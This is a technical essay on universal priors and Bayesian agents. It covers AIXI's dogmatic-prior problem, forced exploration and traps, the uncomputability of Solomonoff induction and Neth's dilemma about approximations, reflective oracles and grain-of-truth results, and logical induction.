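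### What an agent still learns

Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict the convergence of predictions. In any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The agent with two buttons is right about the left one, but its beliefs about actions it doesn't take may stay wrong forever.

An agent can do badly even at a prediction task if it treats its guesses as actions with consequences. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π guesses every third bit correctly and the rest wrongly. A prior that is dogmatic about π may predict the bits well, but it also assigns high probability to disaster after any guess π wouldn't make. Following π has a value of about 1/3, so the agent keeps following it and gets a third of the bits right, while flipping a coin would get half.

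Leike and Hutter say that an agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because it is too short-sighted for the threat of hell to deter it. This explanation works for deterministic sequences. When π is about to guess wrongly, obeying it earns 0 on that step, so once the agent has learned this, it loses nothing by guessing differently. Its first correct guess against π eliminates ν. The explanation doesn't extend to random sources. If a coin lands 1 seven times in ten and π always guesses 0, obeying π earns an average of 0.3 per step. That is above the threshold of 0.01, so by the earlier calculation the dogma holds, since ν withholds the reward for the disobedient guess itself.

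A Bayesian agent comes to act optimally if its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. In these environments, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike notes that with a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from acting optimally.

Choosing a sensible prior doesn't remove the problem in the general case. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable value would go to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Orseau called the cause the "good enough" effect. At some point the agent decides that its current behavior is good enough and stops exploring, because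 it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. If the world later changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent misses the change.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with an unremarkable prior. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but that step may never come. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and spreads the rest over the possible steps, with later ones less likely. The reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before.

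At the start, trying action 1 once has a value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never pays becomes 102/103. Another try at any later step then has a value of at most 0.455, while staying with action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent stops trying. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on.

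The agent's decision looks reasonable here, as Cohen and colleagues say of AIXI in general. The dogmatic agent stops exploring for the same reason, but with less justification.

### Excluding the bad machines

Since the trouble comes from the prior, an obvious reply is to forbid contrived universal machines. One proposal requires short translations between the agent's machine and some ordinary reference machine U, in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their own examples:

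| | Bits needed to run the bad machine on U | Bits needed to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The requirement excludes the indifference prior for any long lifetime, because running U on the bad machine takes m bits. It does little against the dogmatic prior, because the last entry is only 7 bits with ε = 0.01 (or 8 with the weight of ε/2 used in the 2015 proof). The other direction takes many bits only if π is complicated, and "always press the left button" is about as simple as a policy can be. The requirement would therefore exclude dogmatic priors with complicated policies but allow those with simple ones. Leike and Hutter also point out that it only moves the choice to the reference machine, and Müller's search for a natural machine failed.

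Another idea is to average over all the machines, so that no single one matters much. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that, for sequence prediction, such averages yield exactly the same class of priors as single machines do. One half of the proof shows that any universal prior ξ can be written as an average. Any average c over all the universal priors is lower semicomputable, so it appears in ξ with positive weight. Removing a little of that weight leaves another universal prior, so ξ is a mixture of that prior and c, and this mixture is also an average over all the universal priors.

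Young's theorem therefore means that a badly biased prior is also an average, with nearly all its weight on a single biased machine. To exclude it, we would have to say which averages are fair. The proof uses only mixing and reweighting, so it should carry over from sequences to environments.

In an online discussion of Leike and Hutter's result, several people suspected that any ordinary programming language would avoid the problem in practice. This is plausible, since nobody designs a language to punish departures from a policy, but it is a judgment about languages and the world that no one in the discussion could prove. Someone also asked whether the agent should ignore extremely improbable disasters. That wouldn't help, because the dogmatic prior gives its disaster a probability of 0.99.

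Leike's thesis adds a machine that is harder to exclude, because it computes the same function as an ordinary one. The example concerns AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that follows a program's advice only if a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. Leike alters the universal machine so that it first spends some time searching for a contradiction in those axioms, and outputs an absurdly high value if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search always fails, and the prior assigns the same probabilities as before. But to certify any program, the axioms would have to prove that the search always fails, which amounts to proving their own consistency. By Gödel's theorem they can't, so AIXItl certifies no program and never acts.

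### Forcing the agent to explore

The other kind of reply is to keep the prior and change how the agent uses it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, calculates at intervals how much it can expect to learn from a period of pure exploration. If the amount exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, it explores for the whole period, however much reward it forgoes. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward as AIXI does. If its planning horizon grows slowly enough, BayesExp achieves the weak asymptotic optimality that Hutter had expected of AIXI, for any choice of universal machine.

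Thompson sampling is a less deliberate method, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred would give an environment without the threat. If the best policy in that environment were to press the right button, the agent would press it and learn that the threat was false. Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every computable environment.

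A stronger property is that the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper listed this as impossible, but Leike's thesis explains that it is impossible only for agents that never randomize. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that randomizes its exploration and has the property, at least for the usual kind of discounting.

These guarantees make the choice of machine irrelevant in the long run, as the convergence theorem did for prediction. But they don't limit how much reward the agent may lose along the way. If it falls into a trap where every action gives 0 reward, all its actions are equally good from then on, so it counts as acting optimally. An asymptotically optimal agent must even look for traps, since any of them might hide a large reward. Leike quotes a summary suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it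 is not asymptotically optimal."

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the true environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever. The proof for the stronger kind of optimality goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tried some routine only finitely many times, though the occasion for it kept recurring. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try brings maximal reward forever.
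2. An agent that eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment can't neglect that possibility. It therefore tries every computable routine infinitely often.
3. If some routine destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01 each time, it survives a thousand separate tries with probability below 0.00005, and survives forever with probability 0.

An agent can avoid destruction only if the means of destruction become unavailable, which the paper calls incapacitation. A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal.

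One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Like the dogmatic agent, he expected disaster from an action he had never taken, and avoiding it gave him no new evidence. We approve of the child's caution but not the agent's because we think the child's expectation was right.

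So it is doubtful that any fixed amount of exploration could replace a good prior. A participant in the online discussion imagined two theories of physics that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is. Another participant proposed a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try many actions, so that it discards its dogmas before it acts on its own. The reply was that a prior could give great weight to a world just like ours in which wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, which no training phase could safely test.

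Cohen and colleagues give up asymptotic optimality and propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, perhaps a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. If its planning horizon stays bounded, then in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. We have to trust the mentor not to do anything catastrophic, but it doesn't have to be an expert. Mentee relies on the mentor to judge which untested actions are too dangerous to try, because its universal prior can't be trusted for that judgment.

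## 2015 to 2026: The prior that no one can compute

AIXI and other agents that act on a universal prior need its predictions, which no program can calculate. A reasoner who only predicts has the same problem. The regret bound was supposed to show that M does about as well as any method we could use, so it matters whether we could use M.

### Why M's predictions are harder to find than M

A program's estimate of M(x) only rises as the program finds more inputs that produce x. But the predicted probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimate of this ratio can rise or fall, because each new input raises the numerator, the denominator, or both.

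Suppose the search quickly finds an 8-bit input that writes x followed by a 1, and a 10-bit input that writes x followed by a 0. Two shorter inputs take longer to run, so their contributions arrive later:

| Newly found input | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimate of M(x) | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, writes x1, and 10 bits, writes x0 | 4/1,024 | 5/1,024 | 0.80 |
| 6 bits, writes x0 | 4/1,024 | 21/1,024 | 0.19 |
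| 5 bits, writes x1 | 36/1,024 | 53/1,024 | 0.68 |

The estimated probability settles because its numerator and denominator both converge and the denominator's limit isn't zero. M's predictions are therefore limit-computable. But the program gives no way to tell when its estimates have settled, and more computing can make an estimate worse. If the search found nothing after the third row, the first estimate would be much closer to the truth than the second.

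Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, located M and its variants in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how strong an oracle a machine would need to solve them. An ordinary machine can approximate functions only up to the limit-computable level, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal model of learning to be at least limit-computable. Otherwise, it would be useless in practice. M's predictions meet this requirement, but two attempts to improve M have drawbacks.

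Normalization rescales M's probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1 but keep the same ratio. The normalized prior is never smaller than M, so it keeps dominance. But a program can no longer approximate its values from below. If one could, the prior would be computable, as every lower semicomputable measure is, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable prior with dominance.

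The other is to ignore inputs that make the machine write finitely many bits and then stop. This requires knowing which inputs keep the machine writing forever, and Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal machines the resulting values aren't even limit-computable. Their proof uses a yes-or-no question about whole numbers that no program can answer in the limit, such as whether the n-th program on a list writes infinitely many bits. For each n, their machine has a special input that makes it write n + 1 ones and a 0, then continue forever only if the answer for n is yes. Apart from these inputs, the machine treats 0s and 1s symmetrically, so the values for "n + 1 ones, then a 0" and for the same string with 0s and 1s swapped differ by 2^(−n−2) if the answer is yes and are equal if it is no. A program that approximated the values in the limit could therefore answer the question in the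 limit, which is impossible.

| Prior | Probability of a sequence | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M, normalized | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M without inputs that stop writing (some machines) | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

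Acting is harder than predicting here too. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI isn't limit-computable, but that a version allowed to choose actions within some small ε of the best is.

### A second diagonal argument

The table says that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. The numerical example doesn't prove this, because a cleverer program might avoid the reversals. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that none can. Suppose some program did approximate M's predictions from below. We could then generate a sequence as follows:

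1. Consider continuing the bits written so far with no 1s, one 1, two 1s and so on. For each continuation, approximate from below the probability that M gives to yet another 1, working on all of them in parallel.
2. Wait until one of these approximations exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the bits so far followed by 1s forever form a computable sequence, and M learns every computable sequence.
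3. Write the 1s in that continuation, then write a 0. Return to step 1.

The resulting sequence consists of blocks of 1s separated by single 0s. An approximation from below never exceeds the true value, so M itself assigned a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before each 0. M therefore loses more than 1 bit on each of the infinitely many 0s. But a program generated the sequence, so by dominance M's total loss on it is bounded. This contradiction shows that the assumed program doesn't exist.

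Sterkenburg's construction only requires detecting a probability above 1/2 at some point, however long that takes, whereas Putnam's requires determining at every step which bit has the lower probability.

Leike and Hutter's original proof is less direct. It uses an earlier theorem that there is a sequence made of pairs of identical bits, such as 00 11 11 00, on which M never becomes reliably confident that the second bit of a pair will copy the first. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, it could also approximate a semimeasure that uses M's predictions for the first bit of each pair and is certain that the second will copy it. M would have to dominate that semimeasure, which would force M to learn the copying rule and contradict the theorem.

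This failure is consistent with the regret bound. A computable predictor that gives each first bit probability 1/2, then predicts with certainty that the second bit will match it, loses 1 bit per pair. M's total loss can exceed this predictor's by at most a constant. Since M's losses on the second bits grow without limit, M must make up for them by predicting the first bits better than chance. No program can generate a sequence on which M fails this way, because M's predictions converge to any sequence a program generates.

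### The same problem at every level

Sterkenburg shows that no predictor is the best among all limit-computable predictors. We might count all of these predictors as available methods, since M's predictions are limit-computable.

An oracle that answers whether any given program ever halts would let a machine calculate any limit-computable predictor. To find a prediction to within 0.01, the machine uses the oracle to check whether the approximations ever move by more than 0.01 after stage 1, then after stage 2, and so on, until the answer is no. The machine can then run Putnam's construction against the predictor. The resulting sequence is itself limit-computable, so another limit-computable predictor predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor loses about a bit or more per step. This applies to every limit-computable predictor, including normalized M.

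We could try Levin's solution again, and widen the class to everything that a machine with the oracle can approximate from below. That class has a universal member, but its predictions fall outside the class because the blocks-of-1s construction also works with the oracle. The two arguments alternate all the way up the hierarchy. (Reflective oracles, which may answer some questions at random, are an attempt to avoid this regress.)

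### A method nobody can use

M belongs to Levin's class and dominates every member, so the class seemed to supply what the argument modelled on Reichenbach's needed. But the members of the class assign probabilities to whole sequences, while a prediction method, as Sterkenburg points out, consists of conditional probabilities. He adds that M's conditional probabilities are harder to approximate than M itself.

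A forecaster who wants to use M to announce the chance of rain by eight each morning can't wait for the approximations to settle, so she has to stop at some point. If a program could follow her stopping rule, such as stopping after a billion steps, her forecasts come from a computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, some computable pattern then makes her lose about a bit a day forever, while a computable rival loses nothing. Giving the search more time each day doesn't help if a program can calculate the schedule. If no program could follow her rule, then, as Sterkenburg says of such decisions, M was never within effective reach.

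The regret theorem is still true, and a weaker form of it applies to methods people can use, such as a computable mixture of Carnap's laws of finite span. (A program can list these laws if their probabilities are all fractions.) But someone has to choose the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover predictors that aren't on it.

M learns every computable pattern and is nearly computable, so one might defend it as the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally call it unsatisfactory on both. If both are requirements, he says, we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists. If we drop computability, he sees little reason to prefer M to ξ, the mixture of all computable measures, which is simpler to define and gives genuine probabilities.

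### M as an ideal

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could use M directly. In 1997 he wrote that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, which looks for norms of rationality that limited reasoners can approximate but not satisfy. Complete consistency among one's beliefs might be such a norm.

The usual way to approximate M is to limit how long each program may run. As the limit grows, the estimates of M(x) rise towards the true value, but the resulting predictions don't always get closer to M's.

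We can also use M to judge predictors after the fact, but only to show that they did worse than M. Any lower bound on M(x) gives an upper bound on M's total loss on x. If a predictor has lost 5,000 bits on some data and we then find a 3,000-bit program that outputs the data, the predictor has lost at least 2,000 bits more than M. If we find no such program, the predictor may still have lost far more than M, because a short program may exist that we haven't run for long enough.

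### Neth's dilemma

Neth grants for the sake of argument that an unattainable ideal may still be valuable. He also grants that long-run convergence gives the universal prior some objectivity, even though it doesn't settle what to predict after finitely many observations. But he objects that defenders of M can't rely on both convergence and computable approximations, because the approximations need not converge. The defenders appeal to the convergence of different universal priors when critics complain that M depends on an arbitrary machine, and to computable approximations when critics complain that M is uncomputable.

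The convergence reply uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If every event with positive probability under prior p also has positive probability under prior p′, then with probability 1 under p, the probabilities the two priors assign to all events converge as both are updated on the same data. Normalized universal priors meet this condition in both directions because they dominate each other. Computable priors may not meet it, because Putnam's argument shows that each computable prior assigns probability 0 to some computable sequence, and another computable prior may assign that sequence positive probability.

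For example, let C be the fair coin, and let B give weight 1/2 to "always 0" and weight 1/2 to the coin. Putnam's construction applied to C produces 0s forever. After ten 0s, B gives another 0 probability 0.9995, while C still gives it 0.5. As the 0s continue, B's probability that a 1 will ever come falls towards 0 while C's remains 1, so their disagreement approaches the maximum possible. B itself gives the all-0 sequence probability 1/2. A 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart generalizes the example by showing that, whenever the condition fails, p must give positive probability to the two priors approaching maximal disagreement.

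Two people could reach such different approximations because they started from different universal machines, or because they used different methods of approximation on the same machine. Finding a uniquely natural machine would therefore remove only the first cause. Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability 0 would restore convergence, but they would then all give probability 0 to some of the same computable sequences. Ruling out those sequences would be an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and M was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

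A referee for Neth's paper suggested the reply that someone could adopt M as their prior and treat the approximations only as tools for calculating its probabilities, in which case disagreement among the tools wouldn't matter. Neth accepts that this would work if anyone could adopt M. He doubts that anyone can, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

The doubt seems reasonable, even though we approximate other things we can't write down in full. An engineer who uses 3.14159 for π can calculate how large her error is and reduce it as far as she needs to. No program can do this for M's predictions, since such a program would make them computable. Someone who claims to hold M as a prior therefore can't tell whether the number they act on is close to the one they claim to believe.

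The disagreements may also be less arbitrary than the example of B and C suggests. Suppose one person approximates M on machine U with a time limit, and another does so on machine V with a limit long enough to run all the same programs after a c-bit prefix. Every program that counts in the first approximation also counts in the second, with c extra bits. The second person's total is therefore at least 2⁻ᶜ times the first's, so their regret relative to the first never exceeds c bits. If the first approximation learns a pattern, so does the second, and a lasting disagreement about a pattern can arise only when the larger search has found something that the smaller one missed. This only partly answers Neth, because the time limits must match in this way, there is no guarantee about the first person's regret relative to the second, and normalizing the two approximations can invalidate the bound.

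The simplest way out is to give up the convergence reply, as Solomonoff in effect did when he came to accept the choice of machine as subjective. Neth says that his argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never thought that people with different priors were guaranteed to agree. The argument does count against anyone who claims both that M is an objective starting point and that we can use M by approximating it.

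### What counts as an approximation

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg endorses Neth's observation and adds a more basic objection. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the predictor an approximation of that machine's prior.

For any computable predictor P, we can build a universal machine on which a time-limited search gives nearly the same predictions as P for a million bits. If the first input bit is a 0, the machine uses the remaining input as coin flips to generate data with P's probabilities. If the first bit is a 1, the machine waits until P would have had time to generate a million bits, then runs an ordinary universal machine on the remaining input. The new machine is universal because it can run every program after a 1. But a search that ends before the wait is over finds only inputs that start with 0. Its estimate for each nonempty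 sequence can get as close as we like to half of P's probability, and the half cancels when we condition on the bits seen so far. P could be Laplace's rule, or an anti-inductive predictor that predicts every run of 1s will end.

So calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction doesn't distinguish it from any other method. The example does choose the machine to suit the predictor. If we fix an ordinary machine first, a given time limit determines a particular approximation, and most predictors won't resemble it. But then the ideal depends on a choice of machine that dominance doesn't justify, since every universal prior has dominance. The convergence reply was supposed to make that choice harmless, but Neth's argument shows that it can't do so for approximations.

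Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the model's next-word predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. They turn each text into a program by compressing it with the model, and build the model's trained parameters into the universal machine so that the parameters add nothing to the program's length. Sterkenburg doesn't discuss their paper, but his general objection applies to this step, because one could build any other computable predictor into a machine in the same way. Also, the sum over these programs is only a lower bound on M, and a lower bound's predictions need not be close to M's.

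Sterkenburg separates the question of whether M describes what machine-learning researchers are doing from whether they should try to approximate it. He allows that M may well have inspired some researchers, but he argues that the advice to approximate it gives them little guidance, because it leaves open which universal prior to approximate and which approximation will predict better in the near future. He adds that every approximation loses the property that made M attractive. He thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether reaching it required so much mathematics.

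Adding the premise that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight wouldn't help, since every predictor favors simplicity by some measure of description length. Sterkenburg recommends asking instead which assumptions a learning method makes and what kinds of data they suit.

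## 2015 to 2026: Reasoners that belong to their own hypothesis class

Computable approximations to the universal prior leave out some computable patterns, but the uncomputable ideal leaves out worlds that depend on its own predictions. It is a mixture of all the computable measures, and because the mixture isn't computable, its components can't include such a world. Examples are a market that moves in response to a forecaster's published forecasts, and a game against an opponent who reasons the same way as the player.

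*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has access to the other's source code. If the first shows heads and the second predicts this, the second shows tails. But if the first could predict that, it would have shown tails as well, so they can't both predict correctly. If each tries to simulate the other, neither finishes. An oracle that determines which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't in general answer questions about programs that consult it.

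### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and her co-authors therefore define a different oracle, which they call reflective. A program can ask it whether some program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

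This exception removes the liar paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T's own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, that probability would be 0, and if it always returned no, it would be 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes with probability 0.7, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

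Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. The oracle's answer probabilities determine how every program behaves, and that behavior determines which probabilities are acceptable. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities is acceptable given the behavior it produces.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never halts, the oracle answers as if T's probability of outputting 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8. Every program that predicts one bit at a time therefore yields a genuine measure. A program can list these measures by listing the programs, which is impossible for the computable measures. Programs can also calculate one another's predictions by querying the oracle about whether a probability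 exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of length 1/1,024.

### A mixture inside its own class

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that a universal mixture over such programs can itself be one of them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a fuller version of the construction. Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that all these measures give to x. If the weights add up to 1, a program with the oracle can calculate S directly. Weights based on program length add up to less than 1, so the construction uses a program Q that consults the oracle about itself:

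1. After the bits x, Q finds the probability Q(x) that its own earlier predictions gave to x.
2. It outputs the next bit b with probability S(xb)/Q(x). It can do this because a program with the oracle can approximate S from below, and that is enough to sample from.
3. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the rest to 0 or 1, which can only raise Q's predictions.

Multiplying the prediction in step 2 by Q(x) shows that Q(xb) is at least S(xb). So Q, which belongs to the class, dominates every measure in it. M has both properties too, but its predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. With a reflective oracle, a program can calculate both Q and its predictions.

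Putnam's argument can be tested on Q with a program D that asks the oracle whether Q gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then writes the less likely bit. Whenever Q's prediction differs from 1/2, D's output is certain and Q loses more than 1 bit relative to D. On the remaining steps, Q's expected regret relative to D is at least 0. Dominance caps Q's total expected regret. If the cap is 100 bits, Q's prediction differs from 1/2 on fewer than 100 steps on average. On all other steps Q predicts exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random and D is no longer certain of its own next bit.

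Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that Q dominates every hypothesis that a program can compute from Q's own forecasts. Its regret relative to such a hypothesis is at most the length in bits of the program that does so, plus a constant. This covers the sequences of paired bits on which M can fail to learn that the second bit copies the first. Consider a hypothesis that uses Q's forecast for the first bit of each pair and is certain that the second will match. It ties with Q on the first bits and loses nothing on the second, so Q's regret relative to it is exactly Q's total loss on the second bits. If the cap is 200 bits, Q gives the correct second bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 200 times. (Normalizing M also removes the failure, as Kusum notes, but M's normalized predictions don't come with a class that contains everything computed from them.)

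The same argument gives Kusum a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. This is compatible with Oakes's proof that no prior is calibrated on every sequence in the ordinary sense. The counterexample requires a hypothesis to separate forecasts just below 1/2 from those just above it, and a hypothesis computed from Q's forecasts can't do this because it uses them only to finite precision.

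### Agents that model one another

Economists encountered the problem of self-inclusion in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in infinitely repeated games. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. This condition is called a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because the other players are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs. The class of strategies that everyone considers must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

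Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any beliefs about their members. In the prisoner's dilemma that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. One such class consists of the strategies "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", one for each t. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to some beliefs is outside the class.

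Reflective oracles give a class that contains every computable strategy. To choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.4, an agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The agent's best response is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove this for every prior over the class, provided a program can approximate the prior from below.

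Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper didn't correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a solution for players who know the game and share a reflective oracle. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian never needs to randomize.

This depends on exact ties. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that if we add a small random real number to each payoff, ties almost never occur. Rational players then don't randomize, and they can't all learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can complete non-halting programs in whatever way makes the two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is consistent, but it relies on fine-tuning by the oracle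 that nothing in the players' reasoning explains.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that they will learn to play best responses. Suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins the other. Each could do better, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that dogmatic priors can keep both players on fixed sequences like these forever. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1.

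### What the oracle leaves open

No reflective oracle is computable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct one that is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first few questions, checks them against programs run for a few steps, then refines the answers and adds more questions. It backtracks when it reaches a dead end. The answers eventually settle, but anyone who wants to use Q can't tell when they have, which is the same problem the forecaster who wanted to use M faced.

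There is also more than one reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to drive on the left, for both to drive on the right, or for each to choose by tossing a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. Wyeth and colleagues note that any measure is computable relative to some reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output distribution to a program that never outputs anything.

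This makes the choice of oracle a more serious problem than the choice of universal machine. Any two universal machines yield priors whose total losses stay within a fixed number of bits of each other. But Q loses at least a bit on every step of the sequence that always contradicts its more likely prediction. Some other reflective oracle makes that sequence computable, so a universal mixture built with that oracle has a bounded loss on it, and the gap between the two losses grows without limit. Two reasoners with different oracles may therefore lack even the weak agreement that dominance provides. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all players share an oracle, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to sharing one.

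Q passes two of the three tests. Like every prior, it has the lowest expected log loss by its own probabilities, and its regret bound holds on every sequence. It fails the third test, separating good priors from bad ones, because the mixture weights can still be chosen freely, and that freedom was enough to construct the dogmatic prior. Kusum proves that we can choose an optimal predictor whose class consists of exactly the hypotheses computable from its own forecasts. This is the closest result I know of to a prior that determines its own standard of comparison, but it doesn't determine which such predictor we should adopt.

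### A reasoner that no efficient bettor can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give up the oracle and present an algorithm that computers could run in principle. They replace dominance with a related condition about betting. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets on each bit at odds that a prior P regards as fair, dividing their money according to the probabilities of a rival ν. After the bits x, they have ν(x)/P(x) dollars. If P is a mixture that gives ν a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, they can never have more than $1,024. Dominance therefore means that no bettor in the class can increase their money without limit at P's odds, and it sets an explicit cap for each one.

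A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, computed by a polynomial-time program, which is one whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" always sold for 20 cents, a trader who sold one a day would pay out $1 about one day in ten and make an average profit of about 10 cents a day. The criterion therefore rules these prices out.

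The algorithm combines all the traders into one, giving each a weight and a budget, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the traders' orders change continuously with the prices.

Since the algorithm is computable, Putnam's theorem implies that it must fail to predict some computable sequence. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 1/2". The market's price for such statements converges to 1/2, and the price on day n determines whether the statement is true. A program that ran the market's algorithm could predict every one of them correctly, but that takes longer than any trader is allowed. The guarantee that Garrabrant and colleagues prove therefore protects the reasoner only against efficient rivals. They also prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices,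 which aren't computable, dominate the universal prior, and that the universal prior doesn't dominate them.

### What self-trust certifies

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor has a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to proof systems. Let φₙ be a sequence of statements that a program can write down efficiently, f(n) a day later than n, pₙ a probability, and δₙ a small positive width. (A program must also be able to calculate f, pₙ and δₙ efficiently, though pₙ may depend on market prices.) Define Aₙ to be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and a number rising steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Write Eₙ for expected values according to day n's prices, and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

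Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Aₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Aₙ]

where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, the reasoner already gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ.

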